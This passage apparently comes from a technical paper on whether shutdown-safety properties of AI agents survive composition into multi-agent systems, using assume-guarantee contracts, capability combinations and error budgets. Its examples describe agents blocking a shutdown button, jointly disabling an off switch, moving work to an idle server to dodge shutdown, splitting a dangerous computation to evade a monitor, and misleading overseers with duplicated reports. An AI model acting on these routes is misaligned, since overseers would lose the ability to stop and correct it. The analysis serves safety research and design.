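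The last option is to treat the combined system as a new agent and prove or test its behavior directly. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that a group of agents is itself a bigger agent. If each agent is deterministic and has limited memory, and its tools respond within a fixed time, a checker can simulate the group until its state repeats. But the number of possible states multiplies with each added agent. If each agent's memory can be in 1,000 states, the simulation may need 1,000 steps for one agent, a million for two and 10¹⁵ for five. Testing a sample of situations takes less computation and requires no agent model, but it has the limits described earlier.

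### Contracts between parts

Engineers who verify hardware and software face a similar problem, because different teams build and check the parts of one system. They often use assume-guarantee contracts. Such a contract is a pair (A, G), where A describes how a part's surroundings should behave and G describes what the part must ensure whenever its surroundings behave that way (*A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems*, 2023). The standard reference is *Contracts for System Design* (2018), by Albert Benveniste and colleagues.

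Suppose two parts have contracts (A, G) and (A′, G′). According to *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), the guarantee for the two connected parts is

$$(G \lor \neg A) \land (G' \lor \neg A'),$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". In words, each part either keeps its promise or didn't get what it needed. The combined assumption is

$$(A \land A') \lor (A \land \neg G) \lor (A' \land \neg G').$$

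The last two terms describe cases where a part's assumption holds but its guarantee fails. These cases never arise if the parts are built correctly, so the surroundings have to satisfy only A and A′. One part can also satisfy the other's assumption, in which case the surroundings don't have to.

This gives a way to derive obedience from neutrality. Suppose a small program halts an agent and everything it has started when an authorised request arrives. The program's contract assumes that nobody disables it (A) and guarantees that everything stops (G). The agent's contract assumes that disabling the program would always require giving something up (A′) and guarantees that the agent does not disable it (G′). If nobody except the agent could disable the program, G′ implies A. So whenever A′ holds, the whole system stops on request.

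Neither contract specifies how the agent decides. Only the proof that the agent fulfils its contract needs a model of the agent, and that proof might assume incomplete preferences. A programmer can verify the halting program without an agent model, like any other short piece of code. The designer can therefore keep each set of premises inside the proof for one part and join only the conclusions, which seems the best way to support one claim with proofs whose premises are incompatible.

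But the method works only when the contracts' assumptions hold. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) counts a contract as satisfied whenever its assumption fails. In the case of the factory on top of the shutdown button, leaving the button clear would have made the agent worse off, so A′ is false. The agent can therefore block the button without breaking its contract, and the halting program never receives the request.

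Circular promises cause a similar problem. Suppose two agents each guarantee to keep an off switch working, assuming the other does. If both disable the switch at the same moment, both assumptions are false and neither agent has broken its contract. To prevent this, each contract could require the agent to keep the switch working at the next step if the other has done so up to now. If the switch works at the start, it then works at every later step.

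Contracts also suit separate parts better than several safeguards in one neural network. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) uses different operations for connecting components and for attaching several contracts to the same component. If a developer trains one network to be both utility indifferent and neutral, there are no separate parts to connect, so the network has to meet both contracts at once. Proofs about networks trained in only one of these ways don't show that it does.

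### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

Checking each part separately isn't enough. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two agents with different capabilities together gain a forbidden one. For example, one agent might be able to run commands on the server that hosts the off switch but lack the administrator's password, while another has the password but can't run commands. The two could disable the switch together, but neither could do it alone.

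Spera notes that security researchers have long known about combinations of this kind. They seem common in practice, since 42.6% of the 900 recorded multi-tool runs Spera examined contained a step that needed more than one capability at once. Spera proposes listing the smallest unsafe combinations, such as command access plus the password. A group of agents is unsafe if and only if its pooled capabilities include one of them. Checking a group against a finished list is quick, but compiling the list can be very slow, and the developers have to know every way capabilities combine.

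Franco and Gershenson show that safety can depend on which agents are paired. In their example, each sender transmits one fixed number, and each receiver does something dangerous only if it gets its own secret number. Suppose sender 1 transmits receiver 1's number and sender 2 transmits receiver 2's. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a list of approved agents that allowed every safe pair would have to include all four. But that list would also allow the dangerous pairing of sender 1 with receiver 1.

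This rules out a list that approves every safe pair and no unsafe one, but not a stricter list that rejects both receivers because some message could make them behave unsafely. Franco and Gershenson call the receivers safe in isolation only because an agent on its own gets no messages. A contract that required safe behavior whatever messages arrived would have excluded them.

Even that standard misses some cases. Franco and Gershenson also construct two agents that never individually run a dangerous program, whatever they receive, but together carry out the same computation, each doing half. A monitor that sees only one agent detects no violation, so the designer needs at least one check that covers the whole system.

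### Stopping every part

Obedience combines better than the other conditions. A system has stopped only if every part has stopped, so the chance that it fails is at most the sum of the chances that each part fails:

$$P(\text{system runs on} \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) \leq \sum_j P(\text{part } j \text{ runs on} \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)).$$

If one part fails to stop in 0.3% of cases and another in 0.5%, the system fails in at most 0.8%. This holds whether or not the failures are related, and even if one part is an expected-utility maximiser and the other has incomplete preferences.

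The rates have to come from the assembled system, though. Suppose a worker program stops when someone asks, and so does a supervisor program whose job is to restart the worker after a crash. Each passes when tested alone. But if both receive a request to stop and the worker stops first, the supervisor treats this as a crash and restarts the worker before stopping itself.

Two agents may each be cautious without being cautious as a pair. Suppose two controllers run a power grid, and either can run it alone. Stopping one does no harm because the other takes over, so a tester who stops them one at a time finds that both are cautious. But if a request stops both, the region loses power.

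Invariance combines better. Suppose a part's behavior changes by at most ε in total when it learns that updates won't work, given the same messages from the other parts. If ε is 0.1% for one part and 0.2% for another, the behavior of the two together changes by at most 0.3%, even if the first sends messages to the second. But this limit grows with every step, so it is a weak guarantee for a run of a thousand steps.

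### Two honest reports

Vigilance depends on what people conclude from all the parts' reports, and two true reports can together mislead someone when neither would alone. Suppose half of the systems of some kind are faulty, and a standard check passes every sound system and one faulty system in five. Out of 100 systems, 50 sound ones and 10 faulty ones pass. Letting a sound system run is worth 1 unit to the company, letting a faulty one run is worth −10, and stopping is worth 0.

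If a manager learns only that a system passed the check, the chance of a fault is 10 in 60. Continuing is worth

$$\frac{50 \times 1 + 10 \times (-10)}{60} \approx -0.83,$$

so the manager asks for shutdown.

Now suppose the system has two parts, and each reports that the system has passed a check. Both reports are true, but they refer to the same check. The manager assumes there were two independent checks, which only 2 of the 50 faulty systems would have passed. Continuing then seems to be worth (50 − 20)/52 ≈ 0.58, so the manager lets the system run. Continuing is actually still worth −0.83 on average, so the manager isn't vigilant. With only one of the reports, the manager would have asked for shutdown.

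A developer therefore can't establish vigilance by approving each part's reports separately. Requiring each report to state where its evidence comes from would solve this case. But a manager who has time to read one report carefully may only skim ten, so a test of vigilance has to include all the reports and a realistic overseer.

### A tool bought for the job

Neutrality can hold for every agent in a system without preventing the system from resisting shutdown. Suppose a company's system has a purchasing agent and a scheduling agent. The purchasing agent can rent a second server that increases earnings by more than it costs, however long the system runs. Later, people try to shut the system down. The scheduling agent can either let the system stop or move the system's work to the second server, which is already paid for and idle.

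| What the system does | Earns if it stops early | Earns if it stops late | Chance that it stops late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents no server | $100 | $200 | 10% |
| Rents the server and allows shutdown | $150 | $250 | 10% |
| Rents the server and moves its work there | $150 | $250 | 90% |

Neutrality requires the purchasing agent to rent the server, because renting earns $50 more at either length. Neutrality doesn't determine what the scheduling agent does, because moving the work doesn't change earnings at either length. The scheduling agent therefore chooses at random and will sometimes resist.

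Neither agent has violated neutrality, but Thornley's further premise that resisting always requires the agent to give something up no longer holds, because one agent's ordinary work lets the other resist without giving anything up. The designer could restore the premise by giving the scheduling agent a small penalty for using the server after a shutdown request, or could block its access at that point. But they would have to do this for every tool that any part of the system might acquire.

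Neutrality can also fail for the whole system. Suppose one agent cares only about finishing reports and another only about saving money. The first would spend $50 of the company's money to keep the system running. It is still neutral by its own preferences, because it doesn't value the money. But if the system as a whole would rather have the money however long it runs, it has given up something it values to avoid shutdown.

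### An error budget

Since real mechanisms sometimes fail, a combined guarantee should include a bound on the utility lost to those failures. Suppose the human's utility lies between −B and B. Let p be the probability that the system would fail to stop if asked, and q the probability that the human should ask but doesn't.

The earlier bound on lapses in vigilance extends to a system that sometimes fails to stop. Where continuing is worse than stopping, the human can lose only if they fail to ask or the system fails to stop, which has a probability of at most p + q. The worst such loss is 2B, the difference between B and −B. So

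$$E^{\pi}[U] \geq E^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] - 2B(p+q).$$

If obedience fails in 1% of cases and vigilance in 2%, the human loses at most 2B × 0.03 = 0.06B on average from these failures. If the system is also cautious, the human's expected utility is at least −0.06B. If B is $1 million, the average loss is at most $60,000.

Nayebi's bound is B times the chance of a failure, which would be 0.03B here. It is lower because Nayebi assumes the cases without a failure are worth at least zero on average. Without that assumption, the human can lose the full 0.06B. Suppose stopping is worth B in the 3% of cases where something fails and slightly less than zero in the rest, so that its average value is zero. The failures turn B into −B, and the average falls to −0.06B.

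The designer can divide the 1% allowance for obedience among the parts, for example by allowing ten parts a failure rate of 0.1% each. With the halting program and the neutral agent described earlier, they might allow 0.1% for faults in the program and 0.9% for situations in which the agent can disable it without giving anything up. They can't divide the 2% for vigilance this way, because that figure has to come from observing people with the complete system. Any average harm from stopping counts separately, so if stopping is worth −0.02B on average, the guarantee falls to −0.08B.

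The budget covers one decision about whether to stop. If a system faces a separate decision of the same size every day, the limit on the total loss after a year is about 22B. The budget is also useless if B is enormous, so it suits an agent that pays invoices better than one that runs a country's power grid.

The budget includes no agent model, so one part's failure rate can come from a proof and another's from tests. But a proof gives a rate only for agents that fit its premises. If the developers are 90% confident that a trained agent fits, they have to add the other 10% to its chance of failing to stop. The possible loss then rises from 0.06B to 0.26B, and most of it comes from doubt about the agent model. Direct tests can reduce this doubt. About 300 independent shutdown requests without a failure would give a 95% upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, whatever kind of agent the developers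 had trained.
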